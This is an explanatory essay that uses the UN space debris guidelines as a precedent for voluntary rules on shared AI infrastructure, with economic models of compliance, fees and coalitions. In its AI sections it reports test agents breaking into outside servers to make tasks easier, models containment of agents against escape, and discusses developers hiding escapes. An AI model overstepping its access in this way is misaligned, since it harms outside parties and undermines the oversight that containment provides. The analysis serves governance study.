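# The UN space debris guidelines as a precedent for voluntary rules on shared AI infrastructure

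## Space debris, the UN guidelines and shared AI infrastructure

The Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines are seven voluntary rules for limiting the junk that satellites and rockets leave in orbit. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) adopted them in 2007 after more than a decade of technical work, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them that December. They are not legally binding, and no international body can punish a state or a company for ignoring them, but many countries have written them into national law. That history makes them a possible precedent for AI developers, who also share systems that one user can spoil for the rest: rented computing, common tests, and the networks and software in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) act.

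### Debris and the damage it does

The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines* (2010) define space debris as all man-made objects in Earth orbit, or re-entering the atmosphere, that do not function. Examples include dead satellites, spent rocket stages, discarded sensor covers and flecks of paint. The European Space Agency (ESA) reported about 47,360 regularly tracked objects and about 15,800 working satellites at the start of November 2026. Tracking networks generally follow only objects more than 10 cm across. ESA uses statistical models to estimate that there are also about 1.5 million pieces between 1 and 10 cm and 230 million between 1 mm and 1 cm. These estimates are rough, and NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the millimetre-sized population at about 100 million.

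Small pieces of debris are dangerous because they move so fast. Objects in low orbits travel at 7 to 8 km per second, and because their paths cross at an angle, debris strikes other objects at about 10 km per second on average. At that speed, a one-gram fragment carries 50,000 joules of kinetic energy, about twelve times the energy in a gram of TNT. ESA's *What are hypervelocity impacts?* compares the impact of a sphere 1 cm wide to a hand grenade. The fragment moves faster than sound travels through the metal it hits. The impact sends a shock wave through the structure, which reflects off the far surface. Where the outgoing and returning waves overlap, the stress can exceed the strength of the material and tear pieces loose.

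According to ESA's *Hypervelocity impacts and protecting spacecraft*, debris grains a few thousandths of a millimetre wide leave pits in a satellite, millimetre-sized pieces punch holes, and anything above 1 cm can end a mission. A 10 cm object will most likely break up the whole satellite.

Operators can steer spacecraft away from debris they can track. The International Space Station normally moves when the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, and NASA counts 41 such manoeuvres since 1999. Shields on the station's critical parts normally withstand debris up to about 1 cm, but the station is the most heavily shielded spacecraft ever flown. Pieces between 1 and 10 cm are too small to track accurately and too energetic for most shields to stop. SIDC's *What floats around comes around*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre, notes that these pieces are usually called "lethal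 non-trackable" debris.

### How collisions feed further collisions

In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), the NASA scientists Kessler and Cour-Palais argued that satellites would start to collide as their numbers grew, and that the fragments from each collision would make further collisions more likely. Eventually the debris would form a belt around the Earth, much as the asteroid belt grew according to some theories. They expected fragments from random collisions to become an important source of small debris from about 2000. After that, debris would keep multiplying even if launches added nothing to the total. This process is popularly known as the Kessler syndrome.

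The argument depends on how often objects collide, what a collision produces and how fast fragments leave orbit. Kessler, Johnson and colleagues revisited all of this in *The Kessler Syndrome* (2010), with thirty more years of data.

Any object can hit any other whose orbit crosses its own, so the collision rate rises with the square of the number of objects. Debris from other sources, such as explosions, rises only in rough proportion to that number, so collisions must eventually become the larger source as the population grows. If the population grows by a fixed number each year, the yearly collision rate grows with the square of time and the total number of collisions with its cube.

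Tests on the ground and in orbit indicated that a satellite shatters when a collision delivers at least 40 joules per gram of its mass. A fragment moving at 10 km per second carries 50,000 joules per gram, so it can shatter a satellite 1,250 times its own weight. A 0.68 kg fragment is enough to shatter an 850 kg satellite. The same tests indicated that one such break-up yields 90 to 100 fragments heavy enough to shatter another satellite of the same size, which allows the chain of collisions to continue. A weaker hit produces debris weighing about 100 times as much as the fragment. Most of this debris is too small to break up anything else, but it is still a hazard to working satellites.

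Only drag from the thin upper air removes fragments from orbit, and it weakens with height. Using the 1999 population, Kessler had calculated that the whole region between 600 and 1,700 km was unstable, meaning that collisions would create fragments faster than drag removed them even if the number of intact objects stayed constant. An unstable region may settle at a higher level of debris, but his calculation gave no such level for the crowded zones around 900 and 1,400 km. The number of fragments there would keep rising as long as operators replaced the satellites they lost.

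One collision so far clearly fits the pattern. On 10 February 2009, the communications satellite Iridium 33 and the defunct Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 collided at an altitude of 790 km, leaving more than 1,500 catalogued fragments. Kessler and colleagues knew of only three other accidental collisions between catalogued objects, none of which shattered its target. Four collisions are a small sample, but they occurred at close to the rate the 1978 model predicted, once Kessler and colleagues corrected its assumption about the average size of the objects.

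Cascading is also slow. Kessler and colleagues expected that, at the densities of 2010, the small-debris population would take decades to change much, not the days or hours in which debris closes off space in films and television. ESA (2026), in its annual report on the space environment, still finds that explosions and other break-ups produce more debris than collisions do, but it expects collisions among objects already in low orbits to keep adding debris even if nobody launches anything again. An operator that abandons a satellite today may therefore be adding to a hazard that will last longer than the company.

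### Low Earth orbit and geostationary orbit

Low Earth orbit is the region up to 2,000 km, where most satellites fly and most debris is. How long debris stays there depends on altitude. By NASA's figures, an object below 600 km normally falls back within several years, one at 800 km often takes centuries, and one above 1,000 km will stay for a thousand years or more. The same careless act can therefore do much longer-lasting harm at 1,000 km than at 500 km. An operator can also meet a limit on how long dead satellites stay in orbit simply by choosing a low orbit.

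Geostationary orbit is a ring about 35,786 km above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, matching the planet's rotation, so it appears to stay over one spot, which suits telecommunications and weather observation. The zone that international guidelines protect extends 200 km above and below the ring and 15 degrees to either side of the equator. There is practically no air at that height to drag debris down, so it does not clear naturally. Operators usually raise retired satellites into a "graveyard" orbit a little further out, where they stay. NASA describes the debris problem in geostationary orbit as generally less severe than in low Earth orbit.

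### COPUOS, the IADC and the seven guidelines

Two bodies with different roles produced the debris rules. The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) is a technical forum where space agencies exchange research and identify ways of limiting debris. NASA, ESA and the Japanese and Russian agencies founded it in 1993, and nine more have joined, including those of China, India and France. It has a steering group and four working groups, on measurement, the debris environment, protection and mitigation (Tian, 2024, *Legal aspects of Active Debris Removal (ADR)*). Its thirteen members include the agencies of virtually all the major spacefaring nations. In 2002 the members agreed on a set of debris guidelines among themselves.

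COPUOS is a committee of states that the UN set up in 1958, a year after the first satellite. It works through a scientific and technical subcommittee and a legal one. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) gives its membership as 110 countries, many of which are not significant space powers. The committee takes every decision by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement. At the June 2026 session, the members could not agree even on the report of their own meeting. Any text the committee adopts has the consent of every member government, but Martinez adds that the substance often has to be "watered down" to get that consent.

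The committee's guidelines of 2007 rest on the IADC's technical work, in more general language. In brief, they call on those who design and operate spacecraft and rocket stages to:

1. limit the debris they release during normal operations;
2. minimise the risk of break-ups while a craft is in use;
3. limit the probability of accidental collisions;
4. avoid deliberate destruction that creates long-lived debris;
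5. remove stored energy at the end of a mission, so that the craft does not explode later;
6. avoid leaving spent craft in low Earth orbit for the long term;
7. keep spent craft from interfering with the geostationary region for the long term.

The fifth guideline covers break-ups caused by stored energy. Many past break-ups happened when leftover fuel or charged batteries burst an abandoned rocket stage or satellite, sometimes long after its work had ended. The remedy, called passivation, is to vent the tanks and discharge the batteries. The sixth and seventh guidelines cover post-mission disposal, meaning the removal of a spent craft from a busy orbit. None of the seven guidelines sets a numerical limit. The best-known limit, a maximum of 25 years in low Earth orbit after a mission ends, comes from the IADC.

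### What "not legally binding" means

The UN space debris guidelines "are not legally binding under international law", according to their published text. States should apply them voluntarily and "to the greatest extent feasible", and exceptions may be justified. A government that ignores them therefore breaks no international obligation by that alone, and other governments have no legal claim against it for doing so.

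The guidelines remained non-binding after the General Assembly endorsed them, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are non-binding too. In resolution 62/217 of 22 December 2007, the Assembly approved the guidelines, agreed that they reflected practices national and international organisations had already developed, and invited member states to implement them "through relevant national mechanisms". In the French text of the resolution, *Coopération internationale touchant les utilisations pacifiques de l'espace* (UN General Assembly, 2008), the Assembly also requests more national research on debris, better monitoring and wider sharing of data.

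The phrase about national mechanisms matters most in practice. A state that licenses launches and satellites can make the guidelines a condition of the licence, which binds the company under national law and exposes it to whatever penalties that law provides. A firm can therefore be legally required to empty its fuel tanks even though the guideline is voluntary for its government. Nakamura (2023), in *Norm Formation in Space Law*, finds that the 2007 guidelines have been accepted in many national laws and regulations, and that this has made practice more uniform across countries.

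### Soft law, monitoring and the cost of a breach

Lawyers often call texts like these soft law, meaning agreed rules of conduct that are not legally binding. Tian applies the term to General Assembly resolutions and to guidelines from bodies such as COPUOS, and considers the space industry's voluntary standards alongside them. Soft law sometimes becomes binding later. The Assembly's 1963 declaration on outer space had no binding force, but its nine principles passed into the Outer Space Treaty four years later with only minor changes. Nakamura, a Japanese diplomat and scholar, avoids the term because it suggests degrees of legal force, while practitioners ask only whether a text is binding. The objection is fair as far as legal force goes, but Nakamura still sees advantages in non-binding texts. Governments can prepare them quickly, and they suit technical matters and problems that nobody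 yet understands well.

The word "voluntary" is a bigger source of confusion because people use it in three senses. It can mean that a rule isn't legally binding, that nobody monitors compliance, or that breaking the rule has no consequences. These properties often occur together, but the orbital rules show that they don't have to.

The guideline on clearing low Earth orbit is not legally binding, yet ESA has published a report every year since 2017 with estimates, based largely on tracking data, of how many satellites and rocket stages comply. The guideline on passivation is also non-binding but is far harder to monitor, because a satellite venting its fuel can look from the ground like one making an ordinary change of orbit. Breaking binding law can also have few consequences. Under the Liability Convention, a treaty of the early 1970s, a state must pay for damage that its space objects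 cause to another state's satellites only where there was fault. It is hard to identify the fragment responsible, and harder to prove fault without an accepted standard of care. Private operators told the Japanese government in 2018 that a collision in orbit would expose them to little liability, and Nakamura takes this to mean that the treaty may not deter anyone.

Conversely, breaking a non-binding rule can have serious consequences when whoever controls something the operator needs, such as a licence, makes compliance a condition of getting it. Knowing that a rule is voluntary answers the question of its legal force but not the other two questions.

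### Three kinds of shared AI infrastructure

Shared AI infrastructure means the systems that several AI developers depend on and can damage for one another. It comes in three kinds.

Computing is the most familiar kind of shared AI infrastructure. Few developers own all the machines on which they train and run their models, and competitors often rent from the same supplier. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, has contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers keep their customers' work separate, but a program that bypassed this separation could expose another customer's data or force the provider to shut down machines.

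Evaluation environments are the shared tests and testing software that developers and outside examiners use to measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes one such system, Inspect, which anyone can use and which has an accompanying public collection of tests. If one user posts the answers online, other developers' models may absorb them in training, and then nobody can treat a high score as evidence of ability.

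The deployment environment is the set of networks and software where AI agents act once they are in use. On GitHub, for example, a website that hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, coding agents from several companies propose changes to projects that volunteers often maintain. When an agent submits faulty or malicious code, the maintainers must find it, and if they miss it, the damage affects everyone whose software relies on the project.

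Economists call harm that one user's conduct imposes on others an externality. A dead satellite at 900 km is one example. No international authority has the power to make its owner bring it down, or to police how AI developers treat the clouds, tests and code repositories they share. States and satellite operators have had the UN's voluntary debris guidelines since 2007, so the condition of the orbits is evidence of whether rules without an enforcer can govern such systems.

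## Judging whether a shared resource suits a voluntary norm

The first task in building a voluntary regime is to find out whether users have reason to comply without being forced. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, to the loss of all, because each user gets the whole gain from taking more but bears only part of the harm. In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) count satellite launches as the latest example, because operators do not pay for the collision risk they impose on one another. But some operators bear much more of that risk than others, and the systems AI developers share differ from orbit in important ways.

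### When disposal pays for itself

Suppose an operator must spend c to dispose of a dead satellite. If the operator abandons it instead, the satellite causes expected damage d. That is the probability of each possible collision multiplied by the loss, added up over all operators and all the years the object stays in orbit. The operator bears a share s of this damage through the risk to its own satellites. It will dispose of the satellite unforced only if

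c < s × d

A voluntary rule runs into trouble when spacecraft disposal is worth its cost to operators as a group but not to the operator that pays. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit*, calls the difference between the group's benefit and the payer's benefit an externality gap. Where the gap is large, Turyshev expects too little disposal unless regulation, subsidies or public purchasing make up for it.

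An example with invented numbers shows how an operator's incentive to dispose of a satellite depends on s, its share of the damage. Suppose disposal costs $1 million and an abandoned satellite causes $4 million of expected damage. If ten operators of equal size share the orbit, each bears a tenth of the damage, or $0.4 million, so none of them will spend $1 million on disposal. An operator that abandons its satellite saves a net $0.6 million and leaves the other nine with $3.6 million of damage. If one operator instead bears 60% of the damage, abandoning a satellite would cost it $2.4 million, so it pays for disposal without any pressure. At these prices, disposal saves an operator money only if its share is above 25%.

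A licensing authority can get the small operator to choose disposal without charging it for all the harm. A penalty of $0.6 million raises the cost of abandonment to $1 million, which is also the cost of disposal, so the operator is indifferent. Any larger penalty makes disposal the cheaper choice. This assumes the authority detects every breach and collects every penalty. If it penalises only half the offenders, the penalty must be $1.2 million to have the same effect.

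### What disposal really costs

In practice, disposal often costs less than $1 million. *Cost and Benefit Analysis of Mitigating, Tracking, and Remediating Orbital Debris* (Locke, Colvin and colleagues, 2024), a NASA study, estimates the cost of launching the extra fuel that a satellite at 1,000 km needs to reach an orbit from which it will fall within five years. Depending on the engine, this costs roughly $2,300 to $11,100 for the smallest class of satellite and $170,000 to $831,000 for the largest.

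The same study estimated that cutting the limit from 25 years to 15 would bring operators benefits worth 20 to 750 times the cost. Under the condition above, an operator gains by complying if it receives more than 5% of the benefits at a ratio of 20, or more than about 0.13% at a ratio of 750. Each of ten equal operators would receive 10%, so on these figures each should comply without being forced, and the invented example looks too pessimistic.

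The figures probably overstate the case for compliance, though. They include the cost of fuel but not the income an operator loses by retiring a satellite that still works. They also count benefits over 30 years with no discount for delay, and a company whose satellites last five years may not survive long enough to receive them. Rao, Locke and Colvin, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Debris Risk Reduction Portfolios*, put the cost of a 5-year rule for the whole low-orbit fleet at only $8 million at the start and $2 million a year afterwards, but they used the most optimistic cost estimates and ignored the expense of fitting larger engines. Operators' own estimates are less optimistic. According to *The Economics of Space Debris in Perspective*, a conference paper, operators in geostationary orbit put the combined cost of protection and mitigation at 5 to 10% of a mission's total cost.

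The damage is harder to estimate than the cost. Rao, Locke and Colvin valued their best package of debris measures at $2.97 trillion using a model based on NASA's estimates of small debris, and at $281 billion using one based on ESA's. Locke and colleagues found that in two of their three models, the 25-year rule did more harm over 30 years than leaving dead satellites where they were, because disposal moved them down into busier orbits. An operator that doesn't want to pay can choose whichever estimate of the damage supports its position.

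### Five properties compared

Five properties of a shared system determine whether the condition is met. The number of users and whether damage falls on the user who caused it largely determine s. Longer-lasting damage makes d larger, though much of that damage occurs after the responsible managers have left. The ability to exclude users and to trace damage to its source matters because it allows someone to add a penalty. The table's entries for AI are judgements based on how the systems work, since nobody has measured these properties as ESA and NASA have measured debris.

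| Property | Orbit | Rented computing | Evaluation environments | Deployment environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone exclude a user? | No international body can, but a state can refuse its own companies | Yes, the provider can close an account | Only from private tests | In part: a website can block an account, but nobody controls the whole internet |
| How long does damage last? | Years below 600 km, centuries at 800 km, indefinitely in geostationary orbit | Hours or days for an outage; permanently for stolen data | Permanently for a leaked test, though developers can write another | Minutes for an error that a maintainer reverses; years for hidden malicious code |
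| Does it fall on the user who caused it? | In proportion to that user's exposure in the affected orbits | In part, through lost service and contract terms | In part, but a leak can also raise the culprit's scores | Very little; most of it falls on maintainers and the public |
| Can others trace it? | Abandoned satellites, yes; small fragments, rarely | Usually, through the provider's records | Rarely | Sometimes, if an account leads back to the developer |
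| How many users matter? | Few: one operator has about 65% of working satellites | A few large customers at each provider | Few developers, but anyone can leak a public test | Very many |

Orbit is the hardest of these resources to exclude users from. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim any part of space, so no government can own an orbit and rent out places in it. Rao and Rondina (2022), in *The Economics of Orbit Use*, compare the result to an open fishery on the high seas. They add that physically keeping a user out would be difficult without creating more debris, and that a company whose own government refuses permission may launch from another country, as has happened at least once. Cloud providers can exclude users without these difficulties. Public websites and published tests are more like orbit, because their value depends on being open to anyone.

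Orbital damage also lasts longer than most of what one AI developer can do to another. China destroyed its own weather satellite Fengyun-1C in a weapons test in 2007, and *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) reports that about 2,100 of the more than 3,500 fragments were still in orbit in 2026. The paper's mathematical model assumes that satellites become worse at dodging debris as the number of fragments grows, because tracking and planning capacity runs short. Under that assumption, an orbit can settle into either of two stable states, one with little debris and one with a lot. If launches rise past a tipping point, the number of fragments stays low for a while and then jumps. Returning to the previous launch rate does not undo the jump. In the paper's worked examples, operators had to cut launches to between 15 and 39% below the tipping point to recover. Operators who wait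 for visible harm before cutting launches may therefore wait too long. The model is highly simplified and treats one band of altitude in isolation, so the percentages illustrate the effect and should not be read as forecasts.

AI developers can usually repair damage to shared infrastructure sooner than satellite operators can clear debris. A maintainer can reverse a faulty code change, and a testing body can replace a leaked test, although the replacement costs money. Faster recovery gives users of AI systems more chances to learn from a mistake. The exceptions are stolen data and stolen models, because their owners cannot ensure that every copy is deleted.

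The companies with the most to lose from orbital collisions often do not own the objects that will cause the most trouble. Turyshev finds that working satellites are concentrated at 500 to 600 km, while the long-term hazard is greatest near 850 km, where heavy dead objects stay in orbit for a very long time. Debris from that altitude eventually drifts down through the working satellites' orbits, so companies cannot protect themselves merely by cleaning up after their own fleets.

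Outsiders can check a rule about what satellite owners leave in orbit, but checking a rule about how AI developers run their tests requires evidence from inside the company. A dead satellite is large, has a registered owner and stays in view for years, so the careless act is easy to see, even though the victim of a later collision with a small, untracked fragment can seldom identify its owner. With AI, the victim often sees the damage plainly, as an outage or a malicious piece of code, but the careless act happens inside a company, where an engineer leaves a network connection open or lets test answers into the training data.

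The number of users that matter in orbit has fallen sharply. *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026), a catalogue kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, counted 17,316 active satellites on 26 November 2026, of which 11,177, about 65%, belonged to SpaceX's Starlink network. The operator with 60% of the damage in the example is therefore plausible, although a share of satellites is only a rough guide to a share of damage. A large operator takes more account of the harm it does to itself, but not of the harm it does to others, and Rao and colleagues warn that it might deliberately impose risk on competitors. Size brings other problems too. *Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use* compares two competing satellite networks with publicly regulated ones and finds that regulation could raise the yearly benefit to society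 by up to 12%.

### An AI example: containing test agents

The same condition applies when a developer tests agents that can reach outside systems. An agent given a difficult task and an internet connection might break into a stranger's server because that makes the task easier, as agents have already done in real tests. The developer can contain the agent by building imitation websites for it to use, blocking other connections and having someone watch the test, but these measures cost money and slow the work.

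Again with invented numbers, let containment cost $2 million for a series of tests. Without it there is a 5% chance of an escape that does $100 million of harm, so the expected damage is $5 million. It divides as follows:

- the developer bears 20%, or $1 million, in repairs, lost contracts and embarrassment;
- other developers bear 15%, or $0.75 million, because cloud providers and websites tighten their rules for everyone;
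- people outside the industry bear 65%, or $3.25 million.

Containing the agent would cost the developer $2 million and save it only $1 million, so the developer does not do it. Society would gain $3 million from containment, after subtracting the cost. So far, the case resembles that of the small satellite operator.

Ten satellite operators who made a binding agreement would dispose of every satellite, because together they bear the full $4 million of damage. The AI developers together bear only 35% of the damage, or $1.75 million, which is still less than the cost of containment, so even a perfectly enforced agreement that served only their joint interest would leave the agent uncontained. For harms of this kind, liability, regulation or contract terms must make the developers bear outsiders' losses too.

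An extra expected cost of $1 million would make the single developer indifferent. The size of the penalty needed depends heavily on its timing. If a cloud provider inspects the containment before each series of tests, and refusal would cost the developer $1 million, the inspection is enough. If the provider acts only after an escape, the developer faces the penalty in one case out of twenty, so the penalty has to be $20 million. If the provider can trace only half of the escapes, the penalty has to be $40 million. A small developer might go bankrupt before paying that much, and a large customer might be too valuable for the provider to lose.

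### What repetition and small groups change

Real operators deal with each other repeatedly, rather than deciding once and alone as assumed so far, so a user who defects this year may lose others' cooperation next year. Suppose the ten equal satellite operators each retire one satellite every year. If all of them dispose of their satellites, each avoids $4 million of damage and spends $1 million, gaining $3 million a year. An operator that defects gains an extra $0.6 million this year, but if the other nine respond by giving up disposal, it loses the $3 million every year after that. Defection is then profitable only for an operator that values a dollar next year at less than 17 cents today.

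The threat is hard to believe, which weakens it as a reason to comply. Once one operator has defected, the other nine would each still gain $2.6 million a year by carrying on without it and would gain nothing by giving up, and the defector can work this out in advance.

The economist Scott Barrett built a theory of environmental treaties around this difficulty. Barrett calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining. In Barrett's models, a self-enforcing agreement tends either to have few members or to require little of them when cooperation would bring the greatest gains. To see why, suppose each of the ten operators has one satellite to retire, and the members of an agreement dispose of theirs only if this benefits the members as a group.

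Three members together bear $1.2 million of the damage from each satellite, so spending $1 million to dispose of it benefits them, and each member gains $0.2 million overall. If one leaves, the other two bear only $0.8 million per satellite and stop disposing, so the one that left loses its $0.2 million gain. No member therefore has a reason to leave. A fourth operator would gain $0.6 million by joining but $1.2 million by staying outside while the three pay for disposal. The agreement therefore stays at three members and produces a net benefit of $9 million, compared with $30 million if all ten operators joined.

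Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, see a similar trade-off in international rules on AI, where an agreement seldom has both wide membership and strict rules. Their example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Its negotiators weakened its legal duties so that the United States could join, but the United States later left anyway. They suggest that a smaller group might agree on separate parts of the problem instead of waiting for one comprehensive treaty. For shared AI systems, that would favour starting with the few developers who run the riskiest tests.

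The political economist Elinor Ostrom came to a more hopeful view by studying communities that had managed shared resources for decades or even centuries. Hardin had seen only two ways out, private ownership or a powerful central authority. Ostrom found many groups that managed without either, and identified eight things that the successful ones had in common. Chow and Weeden (2012), in *An Introduction to Ostrom's Eight Principles for Sustainable Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, apply the list to space:

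1. the resource has clear boundaries, and the group can keep outsiders out;
2. the rules fit local conditions;
3. most users have a part in making the rules;
4. the users, or people answerable to them, monitor conduct;
5. penalties start small and grow with repeated offences;
6. users can settle disputes cheaply and easily;
7. higher authorities respect the group's right to govern itself;
8. large resources have several layers of organisation, one inside another.

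Chow and Weeden offer the list as a checklist but do not assess orbit against it. Orbit would do badly on boundaries, penalties and dispute resolution. Its users range from armies to universities, and Rao and Rondina doubt that these users have a clear way to settle conflicts. Orbit does better on monitoring, since several countries track satellites, and on layered rules, since national licences sit beneath the UN guidelines. Rented computing easily meets the boundaries test but fails the participation test, because the provider writes the rules and the customers accept them. A single open-source project may come closest to the communities Ostrom studied. Its maintainers know the regular contributors, whereas the deployment environment as a whole has no such membership. The maintainers also write their own rules and can respond to a bad change with a warning before resorting to a ban.

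Ostrom's list also suggests a way around the problem of forgiveness. A group can punish one member without abandoning cooperation if it can withhold something from that member alone. In orbit, such a punishment can harm everyone else too. SpaceX, for instance, gives other operators free warnings of close approaches, as Gopalan and Honnappa note. Withholding the warnings from a careless operator would punish it but also make a collision more likely, and the resulting debris would affect everyone. AI developers and their suppliers can punish one member without spoiling the resource for the rest. A cloud provider can suspend an account, for example, and a testing body can withhold a private test.

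Loss of reputation is another penalty that falls only on the user who behaved badly, provided that customers, insurers and officials know who that is. Ratings can help them find out. *The Economics of Space Sustainability*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that does economic research, argues that such a scheme works only if users accept the rating body as transparent, credible and independent. The OECD also suggests tying good ratings to benefits such as insurance, loans or public funding. If a good rating gets an operator cheaper insurance, a breach that lowers the rating costs the operator money without any change in the law.

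### Charging for the use of orbit

The most direct remedy is to make operators pay for the damage they cause. Rao and colleagues propose an orbital-use fee, a yearly charge on each satellite equal to the extra cost it imposes on everyone else, now and later. In the ten-operator example, an operator that abandoned a satellite would owe $3.6 million to the other nine, which, added to the $0.4 million it already bears, makes it face the full $4 million. The licence penalty of $0.6 million was enough to secure disposal, but a fee on everything in orbit would also affect how many satellites companies launch, which the penalty does not.

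To estimate the fee, Rao and colleagues combined a model of satellites and debris at altitudes of 100 to 2,000 km with a model of company decisions. In the business-as-usual case, companies keep launching until another satellite would be unprofitable. In the other case, launches follow the path that maximizes the whole fleet's long-run value, and the fee is the amount that would lead companies to choose that path. They fitted the physical model to records since 1957 and the economic model to data from 2005 to 2015, then used published industry growth forecasts to project both cases to 2040.

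The best fee began at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rose by roughly 14% a year to about $235,000 in 2040. These two fees equal 0.7% and 11% of the average profit per satellite in 2015, which was $2.1 million. The fee raised the industry's long-run value in 2040 from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion. When Rao and colleagues varied the model's settings within the range that fitted the data, the fee multiplied the value by between 4.18 and 6.49 in 95% of cases. Starting the fee in 2035 instead of 2020 lost about $700 billion of value.

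They also tested whether removing debris could replace the fee. Even when machines removed half the debris every year at no cost, removal recovered at most 9.5% of the value that open access had destroyed. In some runs, it increased the loss by about 3%. Cleaner orbits attract more launches until the collision risk returns to the level that companies will tolerate.

The model's assumptions limit how much anyone should rely on its dollar amounts. It assumes that half of all debris falls out of orbit in each period, which is far too fast for orbits above 800 km. It also assumes that pieces of debris never hit one another, which rules out a runaway cascade, and that every operator obeys the 25-year rule. Each of these assumptions makes orbit look safer than it is, so the case for some fee is probably stronger than the model implies. But the data predate the large satellite networks, and the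 model charges every satellite the same amount. Rao and colleagues describe the projections as correct only to an order of magnitude and think the fee is probably too high for small satellites.

A practical fee would have to vary between satellites. Turyshev suggests setting it by multiplying a satellite's mass by the time it will stay up, the density of traffic, the severity of a possible break-up and the chance that disposal fails. In an illustration, the fee is 1 unit for a small craft at 550 km with reliable disposal, 8 for a two-tonne craft at 850 km, and 20 for an object like a large rocket stage at that height. The OECD describes a tax that operators pay upfront and get back when they prove they have complied, which usefully puts the burden of proof on the company that holds the evidence.

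Countries would not need a world tax office to collect the fee. Rao and colleagues argue that each state could collect it from its own companies and keep the money, as long as all states charged the same amount. But a state that charged less would attract companies, so states would be tempted to break an agreement on the fee, just as they are tempted to break the agreement on debris. Turyshev finds that there is not yet a mature system for pricing the long-term risk of dead satellites.

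Even a perfect fee would not guarantee that orbit stays usable. Rao and Rondina's later model does allow debris to multiply by itself. In their main calculations, a runaway cascade could begin between 2040 and 2184, depending heavily on how quickly debris produces more debris. This could happen even under a single planner who took every operator's losses into account, because the early profits from a large fleet can outweigh losses that come much later. Charging operators for the harm they do one another protects their interests, which may differ from those of people who want to use the orbit in a hundred years.

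### Objections to the comparison

Rented computing has an owner, so the case for treating it as a commons is weak. A cloud provider can write conditions into its contracts and cut off customers that break them, whereas UN members could only recommend their space debris guidelines. A voluntary norm among cloud customers is therefore less important.

But ownership leaves the choice to the provider, whose interests may differ from everyone else's. The provider is harmed if one customer disrupts another, so it has good reason to keep customers apart. It is harmed much less if a customer's agent attacks a stranger's website, and it earns money from that customer. If a strict provider loses business to a lax one, providers face the same problem as satellite operators, with c now standing for lost sales, and a norm among providers could help. Developers that own their machines can also ignore a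 provider's conditions, and published tests and the open internet have no owner who could impose any. Access to orbit is also partly controlled, since a company normally needs some government's permission to launch.

A more serious objection is that AI harm may fall mostly on outsiders. An agent that steals records from a hospital, for example, may not harm other AI developers at all. Space debris can hurt outsiders too. The OECD's *Earth's Orbits at Risk* lists weather forecasts, navigation and climate monitoring among the services that debris could interrupt, and reports an experimental estimate of $191.3 billion in worldwide losses from a runaway cascade of collisions. But debris causes these losses by destroying satellites, so satellite operators are also harmed and have a reason to prevent them.

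The example of the test agents suggests that this objection succeeds wherever outsiders bear most of the harm, because self-interest, even collective self-interest, will not produce enough care there. The best reply is to limit the comparison to matters where developers mainly harm one another, such as leaked tests and failures of shared computing. Publicity can extend the comparison somewhat, because if one developer's accident brings strict regulation on all of them, the others bear more of the damage and have more reason to insist on containment. How much more depends on how governments react, and developers may reasonably guess that governments will react slowly.

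Finally, a developer can sometimes save money by hiding an accident. Anyone with a good telescope can see that a company has left a satellite behind, whereas a developer whose agent escapes may be the only one who knows. Reporting the escape brings bad publicity and may reveal to competitors how the developer trains its models. Suppose an unreported escape has a 30% chance of coming to light, and the developer then loses $10 million. Staying silent has an expected cost of $3 million, so a developer that thinks only of money will report the escape only if reporting costs less than that. Fewer developers would therefore admit to accidents if everyone who did so were treated harshly.

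Governments also say little about what military satellites do, and 430 of the 1,957 satellites working in December 2018 had acknowledged military users, by the count that Rao and colleagues cite. The debris guidelines could work despite this secrecy because a secret satellite still has a visible orbit. AI systems leave nothing comparable in public view, so the evidence has to come from records that the developer does not control. One example is a cloud provider's logs of outgoing connections, though these show that an agent contacted an outside system but not necessarily what it did there. A lighter penalty for prompt reporting would also help. In the example, cutting the cost of an honest report to $2 million makes it cheaper than silence, provided that the developer still expects a 30% chance of discovery.

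## Agreeing on rules that can be checked

The debris rules took twenty years to get from American government offices to the UN General Assembly. Engineers settled most of the content in the first fifteen years, and this long technical phase helped rivals accept one text. Diplomats then took over and left out the numbers, which made some of the rules much harder to check. The order has been roughly the opposite for AI. Since 2024, company and government leaders have backed four sets of promises, but most of the technical details still have to be worked out.

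### From agency practice to a UN text

In 1987 the US Department of Defense adopted a policy of limiting the effect of space debris on its military operations. In his 1988 space policy, President Reagan called on all American space programmes to create less debris. A year later, a group from several government departments said they still lacked a precise description of the debris, better data management, safer operating procedures and new approaches to design. The National Academies' *Orbital Debris Mitigation Guidelines* describes technical agreement within the US as the key first step towards international agreement.

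In November 1986 the upper stage of a European Ariane rocket exploded in orbit, nine months after launch. Engineers from NASA and ESA then began to meet regularly to compare what they knew about such explosions. Similar talks with Japan and the Soviet Union followed. In 1993 NASA, ESA and the Japanese and Russian agencies combined these talks in the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC).

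The founding agencies were rivals in many other areas, but debris was an easier subject than most. Each agency had satellites that the others' debris could hit. The main remedy, emptying the tanks of a spent rocket stage, cost little and revealed few secrets. The delegates could make decisions for their agencies but could not legally bind their governments, so the agencies could share data without admitting fault or accepting a legal duty.

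By 2002, when the IADC issued its guidelines, the Chinese, Indian and French agencies had joined. The members could draw on existing rules. NASA's 1995 safety standard, for example, already set a 25-year limit on how long a dead object could stay in low Earth orbit, and the IADC adopted the same limit.

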